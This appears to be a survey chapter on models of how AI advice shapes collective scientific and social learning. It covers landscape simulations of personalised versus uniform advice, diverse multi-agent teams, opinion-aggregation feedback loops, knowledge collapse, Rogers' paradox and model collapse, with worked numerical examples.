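Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways the advice can do harm, and the drug example illustrates both. Suppose the AI can advise only on the first two choices, and the best team so far is at 000, with a value of .60. Another team is at 110, with a value of .50. If this team explored the third choice, it would reach 111, with a value of .90. If it asks the AI first, it copies the leader's first two choices, moves to 000 and gains .10. It is then stuck on a local peak, and the community may never find 111. A community can therefore agree early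 on a mediocre solution even when everyone who takes the advice is immediately better off.

The other harm comes from advice that doesn't fit a team's other choices. Suppose some team has reached 111 after all, and a team at 000 asks the AI for advice. The AI tells it to adopt the leader's computational choices, 11, but these work well with an injection and badly with a pill, so the change would take the team to 110 and lower its value from .60 to .50. The team rejects the advice after wasting a round on it. With only three choices it had no better change to test, but with twenty it usually would have. When many teams waste rounds like this, they find fewer new strategies for others to copy.

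Uniform advice from an AI is more likely to harm communities with broad expertise in the long run. In the first tenth of the rounds, it brings substantial gains whether teams can handle 5 choices themselves or 15. Once beliefs have settled, communities with narrow expertise keep a small advantage because the AI fills gaps they could not fill alone, but in communities with broad expertise the early gains often turn into losses. A trial that compared research groups a few months after they adopted an AI could therefore show a real improvement and still be a poor guide to the long-term effect.

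### Randomised and personalised advice

One proposed remedy is to vary the advice by having the AI pick one of the ten best teams at random each time and pass on that team's computational choices. When the two halves of the problem are fully separable, this randomised advice preserves the benefits of uniform advice even at high use rates, and does slightly better than personalised advice. When the halves are much less separable (low modularity), it is about as useless or harmful as uniform advice, because a randomly chosen leader's methods are no more likely to suit the team that asks than uniform advice is.

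Personalised advice addresses the poor fit because the AI looks at the asking team's whole strategy and recommends the single computational change that would improve it most. In the drug example, the AI would tell a team at 001 to move to 101, which raises its value from .45 to .70, and from there to 111. A team at 110 would learn that neither change the AI can recommend would help, so it would keep its strategy and could still discover 111 by itself. In the simulation, personalised advice brings substantial gains in the conditions where uniform advice fails. At low use rates, it also preserves or slightly increases diversity, because different teams get different recommendations.

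To check that fitting the advice to each team mattered, the modellers tried another version in which the AI again copied all ten computational choices from an existing team, but chose the team whose choices would work best for the team asking. This also did much better than uniform advice, so the advantage doesn't depend on recommending small changes.

Personalised advice works least well when the halves are completely separate. With K at 9, each computational choice depends on all nine others in its half. This creates many local peaks, and advice that looks one step ahead leads a team to the nearest. The advice also gives no information about the other half, which still needs work. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. So did communities whose members had three quarters of their expertise in the half that the AI could not handle. If Messeri and Crockett are right that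 AI tools draw researchers towards questions that suit the tools, real communities will tend to concentrate their expertise in the half that the AI can handle.

These results depend on a highly idealised AI. It has a complete record of each team's strategy, including choices that real researchers seldom write down, and the exact result each possible change would have. Each query gives it the equivalent of ten experimental results, while a team exploring alone gets one. Some of the benefit may come from this extra information rather than from personalisation itself. An AI that tailored its advice using only published results would lack this information.

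The modellers also tested an AI that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But mistakes do little harm in this model because teams recognise and reject bad advice at once. Real researchers often ask for help because they can't judge the answer themselves, and they may discover years later that a recommended method was unsuitable. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that personalisation could reinforce people's existing biases. Their model can't represent that effect because its agents have no beliefs that could be false.

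Personalised advice did less well in an earlier version of the model. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues let the AI advise on only four of the 20 choices and return the best of their 16 combinations for the team that asked. The community with personalised advice did best when the AI replaced a quarter of the teams' own exploration, but did worse than a community with no AI when it replaced three quarters. Late in the simulation, most queries brought almost no improvement, probably because the AI finds the best setting of its four choices straight away and asking again doesn't help until something else in the strategy changes. With ten choices and one change per query, the advice stays useful for longer.

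At the high use rate, the best results came from a community in which only half the members had the AI. Members with the AI made quick early gains, which the others could copy, and the others kept exploring when the AI had nothing more to offer. Restricting use doesn't require knowing anyone's circumstances. It could be done by limiting queries, which Fazelpour and colleagues also suggest, so that nobody has to go without the AI altogether.

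### Would a diverse team of AI agents do better?

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, accept that a single dominant AI could create a monoculture, but they think the solution is to have many different AI agents work together. They expect a diverse team to consider more hypotheses, because one approach may solve a problem that another can't. They also expect it to keep considering rival ideas for longer, as a few researchers did with the bacterial theory of ulcers. Finally, a team can divide up aims that conflict within one investigator, so that some agents make bold guesses while others check them carefully. Such diversity causes friction and slows coordination in human teams, but Singer and Garzino Demo expect these problems to be much smaller for AI.

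The agents could differ in the randomness of their output, the perspective they are instructed to take, or their training data and architecture. Singer and Garzino Demo see some value in all of these but think it isn't enough for one model to play several roles. If the model's training data lack some fact about a chemical reaction, its imitation of a critic will generally lack that fact too. Singer and Garzino Demo would also reward agents for pursuing different ideas and keep some groups of agents apart, so that a cautious majority can't suppress a promising long shot.

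Randomised advice failed in tightly connected problems, which shows that variety alone is not always enough. This doesn't refute the proposal, because the proposed agents would search for solutions themselves and not just hand out other teams' methods. Experiments with language models test the proposal more directly, with mixed results.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Yang, Qu and colleagues explain this by counting independent lines of reasoning instead of agents. In their model, if each line has a probability α of uncovering missing evidence, the share of the original uncertainty that remains after c lines is at most (1 − α)^c. With α at .3, that is at most 70 per cent after one line and 49 per cent after two. Sixteen copies that reason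 alike count as one line. Giving agents different personas, without changing the underlying set of models, also helped in most tests, typically by a few percentage points. So role-playing may help more than Singer and Garzino Demo suggest, at least for the small models in these experiments.

Models from different developers may still give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports very similar answers to open-ended questions across more than 70 models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent passed the original study's threshold for similarity. Pairs from the original study passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. In Schaeffer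 and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors for time, from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how unusual this is. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

Ability usually matters more than variety when choosing a team. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes teams of three, drawn from eleven small models, that answered multiple-choice questions. Random teams scored about 71.9 per cent, teams chosen for ability alone 74.7 per cent, and teams chosen for both ability and different patterns of error 75.5 per cent. Considering patterns of error added little partly because all eleven models came from different families, so even the teams chosen for ability were fairly mixed. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025)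 reports that diversity often made teams of language models less accurate.

The way a team combines its answers may explain much of the disagreement. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, point out that a diverse team's answers may be worse on average than the best single model's, even when the team's best answer is better. Suppose the single model scores 70, while the team would average 60 by picking one of its answers at random and 80 by always picking the best. The team then beats the single model only if its selection method closes more than half the gap between random and perfect choice.

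Researchers tested teams of AI models on 42 tasks, measuring how often each team's final answer beat a single strong model's. When AI judges selected the answer, a team of different models won 81 per cent of the time and a team of identical models 51 per cent. The diverse team won only 50 per cent of the time when it took a majority vote, and 18 per cent when an AI blended all the answers into one. The judges who selected answers also helped to score them, which inflated the 81 per cent figure. Independent judges found effects in the same direction, but much smaller.

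An AI that merges everyone's proposals into a single summary could therefore lose the benefit of having different proposals. Selecting the best proposal avoids this, but only if someone can recognise it. The teams in the landscape simulation can always do so, whereas scientists may need years to tell which of two theories is better. So diverse AI teams seem most promising where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

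## What happens when an AI learns from the beliefs it helps to shape?

In the landscape simulation, every team could see how good a strategy was, but an AI trained on what people write has no direct measure of how accurate those writings are. It learns from people's opinions, its answers change those opinions, and the changed opinions become its next training data. Acemoglu and colleagues built their aggregator model to find out when this loop brings a group closer to the belief it would hold if it pooled its information perfectly.

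### The aggregator model

Everyone starts with one private signal about an unknown quantity, all equally reliable, and then revises their opinion by DeGroot averaging, except that they now also listen to the AI. Two equations describe each round:

AI's next answer = ρ × its current answer + (1 − ρ) × training average

person's next opinion = (1 − β) × network average + β × AI's current answer

The network average is the ordinary DeGroot average. The training average is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. Its weights, called training weights, add up to one and measure how much each person's opinions count in the AI's data. They may be unequal because some people write more online or because a developer has adjusted them. A person's reliance on the AI is β. The AI's persistence is ρ, which is between 0 and 1, and the AI updates quickly when ρ is low.

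The AI's first answer is the training average of the raw signals. The people do one round of averaging without the AI, and from then on both equations apply. Everyone, including the AI, eventually converges on a single number, so the AI can't divide the group in this model, but it can change what that number is. The learning gap is the distance between the final number and the plain average of the signals.

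### Two people and an AI

Suppose person 1's signal is 0 and person 2's is 3, so perfect pooling gives 1.5. Person 1 puts a weight of .8 on their own opinion and .2 on person 2's. Person 2 puts .6 on their own opinion and .4 on person 1's. Without an AI they settle at 1.0, a gap of .50 from perfect pooling, because person 1 has twice as much influence as person 2.

Now add an AI with a persistence of .5 and equal training weights, and let both people rely on it with β = .5.

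| Round | AI's answer | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.50 | .60 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Final | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The gap falls to .19. If the AI instead gives person 1 a training weight of .9, its first answer is .30 and the group settles at about .56. The gap is then .94, nearly twice what it was without the AI.

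In this example, the AI helps if person 1's training weight is between about .13 and .67, and it closes the gap at .40. The best weight is below one half because the AI must offset person 1's extra influence in the conversation. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a range of helpful weights always exists for two groups if the AI's developer knows exactly how the groups communicate and how much each relies on the AI.

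With equal weights, the AI's first answer was exactly right. The group moved away from it because people kept averaging it with opinions that already gave person 1 too much influence, and the AI then learned from the result. The paper's formula for the final consensus shows how much each part counts:

consensus = (AI's first answer + z₁ × person 1's round-one opinion + z₂ × person 2's round-one opinion) / (1 + z₁ + z₂)

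Here z₁ is .5625 and z₂ is .4375, which gives (1.5 + .5625 × .6 + .4375 × 1.8) / 2, or about 1.31. Both z's are proportional to 1 − ρ, so an AI that updates more slowly gives more influence to its own first answer, whether or not it learned that answer from a fair sample. Raising ρ to .9 reduces the gap from .19 to .06, but if person 1's training weight is .9, the same change increases the gap from .94 to 1.11.

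The benefit also depends on the AI starting early. If it started one round later, it would learn from opinions of .60 and 1.80, and the final gap would be .375 instead of .19. If it started after the two had agreed on 1.0, it could only repeat 1.0. Real AI systems learn mostly from people who have been talking to one another for years, so the model's timing favors the AI.

### Why a fast AI can't be tuned in advance

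Developers rarely know who talks to whom or who relies on their AI, so the main theorem concerns whether one choice of training weights can help across many possible situations. It assumes that people belong to either a majority or a minority, with links more likely within a group than between groups. The ratio of the two probabilities, h, measures segregation. Training weights count as a robust improvement if they reduce the learning gap for every h in a given range and for every combination of the two groups' reliance on the AI.

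Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is a threshold for ρ above which an interval of training weights improves learning robustly. Below the threshold, the set of such weights has measure zero, so it contains at most isolated values that no developer could expect to hit. The proof also shows that no weights improve learning robustly when ρ is .5 or less. The theorem assumes that the range of h extends to fairly strong segregation, more than 20 times the ratio of the groups' sizes.

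An example calculated from the paper's formulas shows why fast updating fails. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and h is 50. The majority should have 67 per cent of the influence on the final opinion, but without an AI it has 80 per cent. Adding an AI with ρ = .5 and training weights that match the groups' sizes can move the majority's influence even further from 67 per cent, in either direction. If the minority relies on the AI with β = .5 and the majority hardly uses it, the majority's influence rises to 96 per cent, because the AI carries majority opinions to the minority and almost nothing back. If only the majority uses it, the flow reverses and the majority's influence falls to 28 per cent.

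No single training weight for the majority makes the AI help both when only the minority uses it and when only the majority uses it and relies on it almost completely. The weight has to be below .11 in the first case and above .91 in the second. A very slow AI avoids this conflict because its answers stay close to the training average of the raw signals, so weights near the groups' true sizes work in both cases.

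The requirement that the AI update very slowly is strict. If h can be anything from 5 to 50, ρ has to exceed about .984, so the AI can replace no more than 1.6 per cent of its answer in each round of conversation. An AI that searches the web for each answer would probably update much faster than that, even if its developer rarely retrained it. *Technohybridism* (2026) similarly describes the social side of the loop as able to operate without any retraining.

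However, the conflict arises from unequal reliance. If both groups rely on the AI equally, then under the paper's formula the final opinion falls between the consensus without an AI and the training average of the raw signals. If the training weights also match the groups' sizes, that average equals the perfect pool, so the AI helps at any updating speed and any level of segregation. The theorem is a good reason to distrust guarantees about an AI whose users are unknown, but it doesn't show that fast updating is harmful in general. Finding out who uses an AI, and how much, might help as much as slowing its updates.

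Acemoglu and colleagues compare this failure to model collapse, the loss of quality in AI models trained on their own output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates model collapse with a fair die rolled ten times without showing a 2, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Someone who reweighted the die to match those ten rolls would make a 2 impossible. Model collapse happens because random sampling misses rare items, whereas the aggregator fails because it gives some people's signals too much influence. Collecting more data would reduce the first problem but not the second. Keeping original human data in the training set could help with both, and *Technohybridism* cites evidence that model collapse is avoidable when synthetic data add to real data instead of replacing them.

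### Majority and minority weighting

Segregation gives a majority too much influence even without an AI. In the example with h = 50, minority members give about 4 per cent of their attention to the majority, while majority members give 1 per cent of theirs to the minority. The ratio is almost four to one, although the majority is only twice as large.

The next table shows the majority's share of influence under different training weights. The majority is again twice the size of the minority and ρ = .5, but now both groups rely on the AI with β = .05. The ideal share is 67 per cent.

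| Segregation (h) | No AI | Majority weight .90 | Majority weight .67 | Majority weight .40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully mixed) | 67% | 69% | 67% | 64% |
| 5 | 76% | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| 50 | 80% | 85% | 73% | 58% |
| 200 | 80% | 88% | 69% | 47% |

An AI that strongly favours the majority pushes the group further from the ideal at every level of segregation, and the gap keeps growing as segregation increases. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for any majority weight above π²/(π² + 1), where π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. With a ratio of 2, the limit is .8. Without an AI, the majority's share of influence approaches this same limit as the groups separate completely, so an AI that gives the majority more weight than this always moves the group further away from the ideal.

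The effect of favouring the minority depends on how segregated the two groups are. When they are well mixed, the majority has little excess influence to correct, so the AI overcorrects. At moderate segregation, the AI offsets the majority's extra influence and learning improves. At high segregation, the groups hardly talk to each other, so the AI becomes the main channel between them. The final opinion then moves towards the weights the AI gives each group, which are too low for the majority. The theorem covers minority-weighted AIs that both groups rely on equally and not too heavily.

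A developer correcting for an underrepresented group therefore can't choose the size of the correction from the training data alone, because the right size also depends on how much the groups already talk to each other. Matching the groups' true sizes is the safest choice in the table, although it removes only a small part of the gap at h = 5.

### Many local AIs or one global AI

Groups often know about different things. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore add a second topic and give each group first-hand signals about only one of the two. Each topic has a local AI trained only on the group informed about that topic. The informed group also relies on that AI more than the other group does. Under these conditions, local AIs improve learning on both topics at every updating speed and every level of segregation.

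The benefit of local AIs can be measured in an example where the right answer on each topic is 1. In the model, people with no information about a topic start with a belief of 0. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and h = 50, the group without an AI ends up at .80 on the majority's topic and .20 on the minority's, so the errors are .20 and .80. With two local AIs at ρ = .5, and with the majority and the minority each relying on their own topic's AI with β = .5 and on the other with β = .2, the errors fall to about .015 and .06.

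The improvement has two causes. A local AI repeats only what informed people believe, so it reduces the influence of those who started at 0. The informed group also relies more on its AI, which makes that group less susceptible to the uninformed group's beliefs. In the proof, the uninformed group's influence is multiplied by 1 − β(informed) + β(uninformed), which is below one because the informed group relies on the AI more.

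A single global AI, by contrast, uses the same training weights for both topics, giving the majority a share x of the influence and the minority the rest. The error is then 1 − x on the majority's topic and x on the minority's, so the two errors add up to 1, as they do without an AI. Local AIs reduce both errors, so theirs add up to less than 1. Replacing them with a global AI must therefore make learning worse on at least one topic.

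The proof is sound, but its practical meaning depends on two assumptions. The first is that people who know nothing about a topic take part as if they were sure the answer was 0. If they said they didn't know, and others gave them no weight, the main problem that local AIs solve would disappear. The second is that a global AI can't vary its training weights by topic. A large language model might well learn to give doctors' writing more weight on medicine and farmers' writing more weight on soil. In the proof's terms, it would then be a collection of local AIs inside one system. The result therefore supports topic-specific weighting more clearly than many small AIs.

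### New evidence does not always break the loop

The learning gap lasts forever in this model partly because people get no new evidence after their first signals. If each person also gave a tenth of their weight to a fresh, unbiased measurement in every round, the influence of the first signals would shrink toward zero, and opinions would fluctuate around the truth whatever the training weights were.

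This rescue can fail if repetition also makes people more certain. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which each person takes a new measurement in every round and updates by Bayes' rule. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, and the AI makes the same mistake about what people tell it.

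Each belief in this model has a precision, which measures how much evidence seems to support it. The AI multiplies the precision of each person's report by a trust factor λ₁, and people multiply the precision of the AI's answer by λ₂. With one AI and N − 1 people, the probability that everyone reaches the truth is 1 if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and zero otherwise.

Each time old evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its apparent weight is multiplied by the product. If the product is below 1, repeated evidence fades and new measurements outweigh it. If it is above 1, the apparent weight of the earliest measurements grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a constant rate and soon has almost no influence. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when both trust factors are .1. All 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1 settled on a false value.

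The theorem doesn't establish how far that value is from the truth. A hundred people with good first measurements might lock in an answer that is wrong only in the third decimal place. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, so large groups don't automatically exceed the limit.

Their evidence that such a loop exists outside the model is suggestive. They studied WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after the release of new GPT versions. In some cases diversity rose over time, perhaps because people learned to use the models for more purposes. A new version may also attract different users or tasks. The study supports the idea that new models change what people write, but it can't show that the changes lead people to false beliefs, since a drop in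 diversity is not necessarily a drop in accuracy.

### What checking against the world changes

People in the aggregator model never consider whether the AI's answers contain their own opinions. A careful person in the two-person example could have done better by accepting the AI's first answer and ignoring all later ones. As an extension to the model, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting people choose how much to rely on the AI in a more Bayesian way. But people would need to know what the AI had learned from, and users of commercial systems rarely know that.

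Using an outside check requires less knowledge. Suppose the true value in the two-person example is 1.5 and the AI gives it even a small fixed weight in every round. Everyone then ends up at 1.5, because the true value is the only input that never changes. The check has to be accurate, because everyone would end up at a wrong value in the same way if the AI kept giving weight to that value instead.

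*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) studies checks of this kind. Rogers' paradox, which comes from the study of cultural evolution, is that an easy way to copy others may leave a population no better off on average, because copiers discover nothing new and their knowledge goes out of date when the world changes. In the simulations, the AI either adopts the population's average or makes the extra effort to learn about the world directly. According to the summary in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), the paradox persists when people can learn from an AI that tracks the population's average, but disappears when they can override the AI and learn for themselves after copying fails. This works only if people can tell that copying has failed. They usually can with a recipe or a piece of code, but often can't with a forecast about the next decade.

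Checking is also central to the model that Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, propose. Their model doesn't record what people believe, only how far their beliefs are from the truth. In each round, the average error in society and the error in the AI change as follows:

society's next error = m × society's error + b × AI's error

AI's next error = γ × AI's error + (1 − γ) × society's error

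Errors die out if m + b is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. Here m is the product of the share of errors that survive checking, the share of information that comes from other people, and a factor for how much sharing amplifies errors. Similarly, b is the product of the share of errors that survive checking, the share of information that comes from the AI, and the share of the AI's errors that a regulator's filter lets through.

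Suppose checking removes 20 per cent of errors, half of all information comes from the AI, and there is no filter. If sharing multiplies errors by 1.1, m is .44 and b is .40. Their sum is .84, which is below 1, so errors die out. If sharing multiplies errors by 1.6, m rises to .64 and the sum to 1.04, so errors grow. A filter that removed a little over 10 per cent of the AI's errors would stop that growth.

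The AI's updating speed does not affect this threshold, because γ cancels out of the calculation. Slower retraining delays the AI's response to society's errors but doesn't change whether they eventually shrink or grow. Segregation doesn't affect the threshold either, although it makes local errors last longer. In the aggregator model, however, both speed and segregation affect the final belief. The results are compatible because Bos and Bosi ask whether errors disappear, while Acemoglu and colleagues ask which belief a group adopts when nothing pulls it towards the truth. In both models, an AI can spread and preserve mistakes even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

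Bos and Bosi's formula doesn't support their further conclusion that heavier use of AI calls for stricter filtering when the human network is stable by itself. If errors would die out among people alone, they also die out with any amount of AI use, so no filter is needed. More AI use can even reduce the need for a filter when errors would grow among people alone. In the example with an amplification of 1.6, raising the AI's share of information from 50 to 60 per cent brings m + b down to .992, and errors die out without a filter.

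This happens because the AI in these equations repeats society's errors without amplifying them or adding new ones, whereas people amplify what they share. An AI that added a constant error of its own would leave society with a permanent error. With an amplification of 1.1 and the other numbers as before, society's error would be about 71 per cent as large as the AI's. The stability result also assumes that the rate of checking is fixed. In an extension of the model, people check less as AI becomes more common or less accurate, so more errors survive each round.

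## Does asking an AI reduce the supply of new evidence?

Finding an answer takes effort, as checking one does, so people may stop investigating once an AI has told them what they wanted to know. Neither the aggregator model nor the bandit model can show what happens then, because the aggregator model begins after everyone has received a private signal, and inquirers in the bandit model always run the same number of trials.

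A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, and if she writes up the cause, other engineers can use her explanation for years. She gains little from the write-up. Economists say that people free-ride when they use shared knowledge like this without adding to it. An AI that fixes the bug gives her the working system directly, so she has no reason to do the investigation that would also have helped other engineers. Even if the fix is correct, the group loses the evidence she would have produced, so an honest AI can still do this kind of harm.

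### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem. In each period, every person estimates two quantities. One, such as how a disease behaves, is the same for everyone and drifts over time. The other, such as the state of a particular patient, concerns only the person's own case. An estimate is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. In the simplest version, people succeed only if both estimates are right, because a doctor who misunderstands the disease can't do much with a good description of the symptoms.

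The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. X is the precision of the group's shared knowledge and Y is the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case. Effort, e, improves both:

Y = prior precision + λ₁ × e + AI's precision

1 / next X = 1 / (X + λ₂ × N × e) + drift

N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much a unit of effort reveals. The AI appears only in the first equation. People consider only Y when choosing their effort, because one person's contribution to X is negligible. A more accurate AI reduces effort because extra precision is worth less to someone who already has a good answer. Less shared knowledge also reduces effort because it makes knowing one's own case less useful.

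The table shows where a group ends up, depending on which AI it uses. It follows from the paper's equations if the cost of effort is e²/2, the drift is .1, the prior precision is .5, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ × N is 10.

| AI's precision | Effort | Shared quantity right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | .29 | 96% | 63% | 60% |
| 2 | .06 | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| 6 | .003 | 55% | 99% | 54% |
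| 10 | .0002 | 29% | 99.9% | 29% |

A moderately accurate AI helps this group. Further gains in accuracy add little because the advice is already nearly always right, while effort and shared knowledge keep falling. Nobody could do better by refusing the advice, since at any given moment it only helps, but people who come later inherit less shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the prior precision, long-run welfare always falls once the AI's precision passes some level.

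Shared knowledge declines gradually in the table, but it can also collapse. Whether it can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1 per cent. If the disutility of effort e is e^α/α, the elasticity is 1/(α − 1), which is 1 in the table. When the elasticity is below 4, every group that starts with some shared knowledge settles at the same positive level, but when it is above 4, a group with too little shared knowledge loses all of it.

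The number 4 comes from the case where X is already small. Drift then destroys precision in proportion to X², so halving X cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. The chance of being right about the shared quantity is roughly proportional to √X, so halving X divides the return to effort by √2. If the elasticity is 4, the group's effort then also falls to a quarter. If the elasticity is higher, effort falls further and the group no longer replaces the precision it loses.

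Above 4, if the AI isn't too accurate, there are three steady states: zero knowledge, a high level, and an unstable level between them that acts as a tipping point. Making the AI more accurate raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet and disappear. Beyond that accuracy, every group ends up with no shared knowledge, however much it had at the start. The AI's advice about individual cases remains just as accurate, but people can no longer use it.

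Better pooling of what people discover always helps in this model. The other remedy is to limit the AI's accuracy, after a temporary ban if shared knowledge needs to recover first. The Stone Center, the MIT research centre that issued the paper, describes both the ban and the limit as necessary, but in the model, only a group that has already fallen below the tipping point needs the ban.

### Rogers' paradox

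Copying can cancel its own benefits even when there is only one kind of knowledge. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and each fact has a 5 per cent chance of changing between generations. Learners find the current answer themselves, which always works but costs .3, so they earn .7. Copiers ask an AI for free. The AI has learned from what everyone wrote in the previous generation, including the copiers. In the model from *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, its accuracy then follows this rule:

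next accuracy = .95 × (share of learners + share of copiers × current accuracy)

The next table gives the long-run accuracy for different shares of learners.

| Learners | AI's accuracy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .95 | .70 |
| 50% | .90 | .80 |
| 20% | .79 | .77 |
| 12.3% | .70 | .70 |
| 5% | .49 | .50 |

While the AI's accuracy is above .7, copying has a higher payoff than learning, so people switch to copying until only 12.3 per cent are still learning. Both strategies then have a payoff of .7, the same as everyone had before the AI existed. The average payoff would be about .81 if 37 per cent kept learning, but any one of those learners would gain by switching to copying. If the AI also wrote half of the text that its successor learned from, twice as many people would have to keep learning to hold accuracy at .7.

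The exact result depends on everyone having the same cost of learning. With costs spread evenly between 0 and .6, and an AI that writes 30 per cent of the text, the average payoff rises from .70 to .84. The gains go to the people with the highest costs of learning.

Collins and colleagues tested the paradox with 1,000 simulated agents in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. The right behaviour changes in 1 per cent of time steps, and an agent who investigates finds it about 63 per cent of the time. Agents with the right behaviour survive more often, and new agents inherit the survivors' way of learning. When all agents investigate, an average of 58 per cent have the right behaviour. The average stayed at 58 per cent when Collins and colleagues added an AI that matches the population's average in every step and can be copied without penalty. It also stayed the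 same when they raised the penalty for agents copying one another, or blocked the AI whenever investigation had a better expected chance of success.

Checking does raise the average. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time, an agent who investigates whenever its answer fails succeeds about 84 per cent of the time (1 − .42 × .37). Checking adds information about the particular answer, whereas blocking the AI in advance is based only on its general reliability. In the earlier example, if a check deducts .05 from an agent's payoff, the population settles into a mixture of copiers and checkers who all have a net payoff of about .93. Checking can spread in this way as long as the deduction is less than .21.

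Checking also requires people who can still investigate. In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI cuts an agent's chance of investigating successfully by a tenth, so ten uses reduce it to about a third of its original value. The population then does worse than when agents check without losing skill. It recovers if agents can also copy one another, because they gradually stop using the AI.

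### When wider use makes the AI worse

An AI trained on AI-written text can lose rare facts, as in model collapse, and can also keep giving outdated answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* measures the second effect by training successive generations of a small language model on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people, each of whom had a 40 per cent chance of moving between generations. Some models built on their predecessor's weights and trained on a mixture of 30 per cent accurate new sentences and 70 per cent sentences written by that predecessor. These models named a former city for 21 per cent of people, compared with at most 3 per cent for models trained only on new sentences. An outdated answer may harm a group more than a missing one, since it gives nobody a reason to look further.

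In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) ask whether people are better off overall when wider use degrades an AI. People work in pairs, and each person can do their share by hand, leave it to the AI, or do nothing. In one case, a share done by hand costs the worker 2 and is worth 2.25 to each partner. A share done by the AI costs 1.5 and is also worth 2.25 to each partner at first, but only 1.25 if everyone uses the AI.

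Without the AI, everyone works by hand and gets a payoff of 2.5. The first person to use it gets 3, so others follow until half the population uses it. By then the AI's share is worth only 1.75 to each partner, and both methods yield 2.25. Everyone, including the people who never used the AI, is .25 worse off than they were without it.

Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always leaves everyone worse off when people would have done the task without it and a stable mixture of human and AI work remains. Those who still work by hand put in the same effort and contribute as much as before, but they receive less from their partners. Both methods give the same net benefit in equilibrium, so those who use AI are worse off too. But for tasks that nobody would have done by hand, the AI helps even if it deteriorates badly.

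The paper's formulas also imply that a partial remedy can make people worse off. Labelling AI text so that developers can keep it out of training data might halve the deterioration. In this example, that would double the loss to .5, because everyone would then use the AI. People gain from the AI only if the deterioration falls below a quarter of its original size. As with Rogers' paradox, much depends on the assumption that people are identical. If some find the work much harder than others, a mixture of methods may simply reflect that difference, and the AI may benefit those who use it.

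Baumann and colleagues' AI deteriorates as soon as more people use it and recovers as soon as they stop. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model a slower process, in which contributions accumulate in an archive that both people and AI learn from. Nobody in this model weighs costs against benefits. Fixed coefficients, α₁ and α₂, determine how much each side adds:

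growth of archive = α₁ × human skill + α₂ × AI queries × share of AI text admitted − obsolete items

In simulations where the AI adds more to the archive than people do and people learn mainly from the AI, human skill, AI skill and the archive's quality all decline. Nettasinghe and Zhao report that admitting less AI text prevents this. However, the simulation behind that claim also uses a human contribution rate five times as high and an AI rate 40 per cent lower, so the result can't be attributed to the stricter rule alone.

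Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the archive equation to Wikipedia data from the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after it. The human coefficient fell from .70 to .22, while the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to .96. The fit used the number of active editors as a proxy for human skill and Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for AI queries. It therefore shows only that the best equation for new pages gave more weight to page views and less to editors after the release. It doesn't show that AI replaced human contributors, because the data don't identify which pages an AI wrote. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the fit a proof of concept and not a causal test. It gives no direct evidence that people investigate less, which the free-rider argument depends on.

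### What the objections attack

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the knowledge-collapse model depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Doctors and engineers investigate partly to protect their licences and reputations and to avoid liability, and many people investigate because they are curious. An AI's answer doesn't remove those motives. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden collapse, which requires an elasticity above 4. It is a weaker reason to doubt a gradual decline, since shared knowledge in the table fell steeply with an elasticity of only 1. Norms that guarantee a minimum of investigation would offer more protection, because they would keep some new evidence coming in however good the AI became.

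In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins challenges a different assumption, that each generation consists of identical people who make one choice about effort and are then replaced. Robbins argues that overlapping generations would change the results about stability. A group in which some people enjoy investigating, or stay on to teach others, could plausibly keep its shared knowledge even when the average person has stopped contributing.

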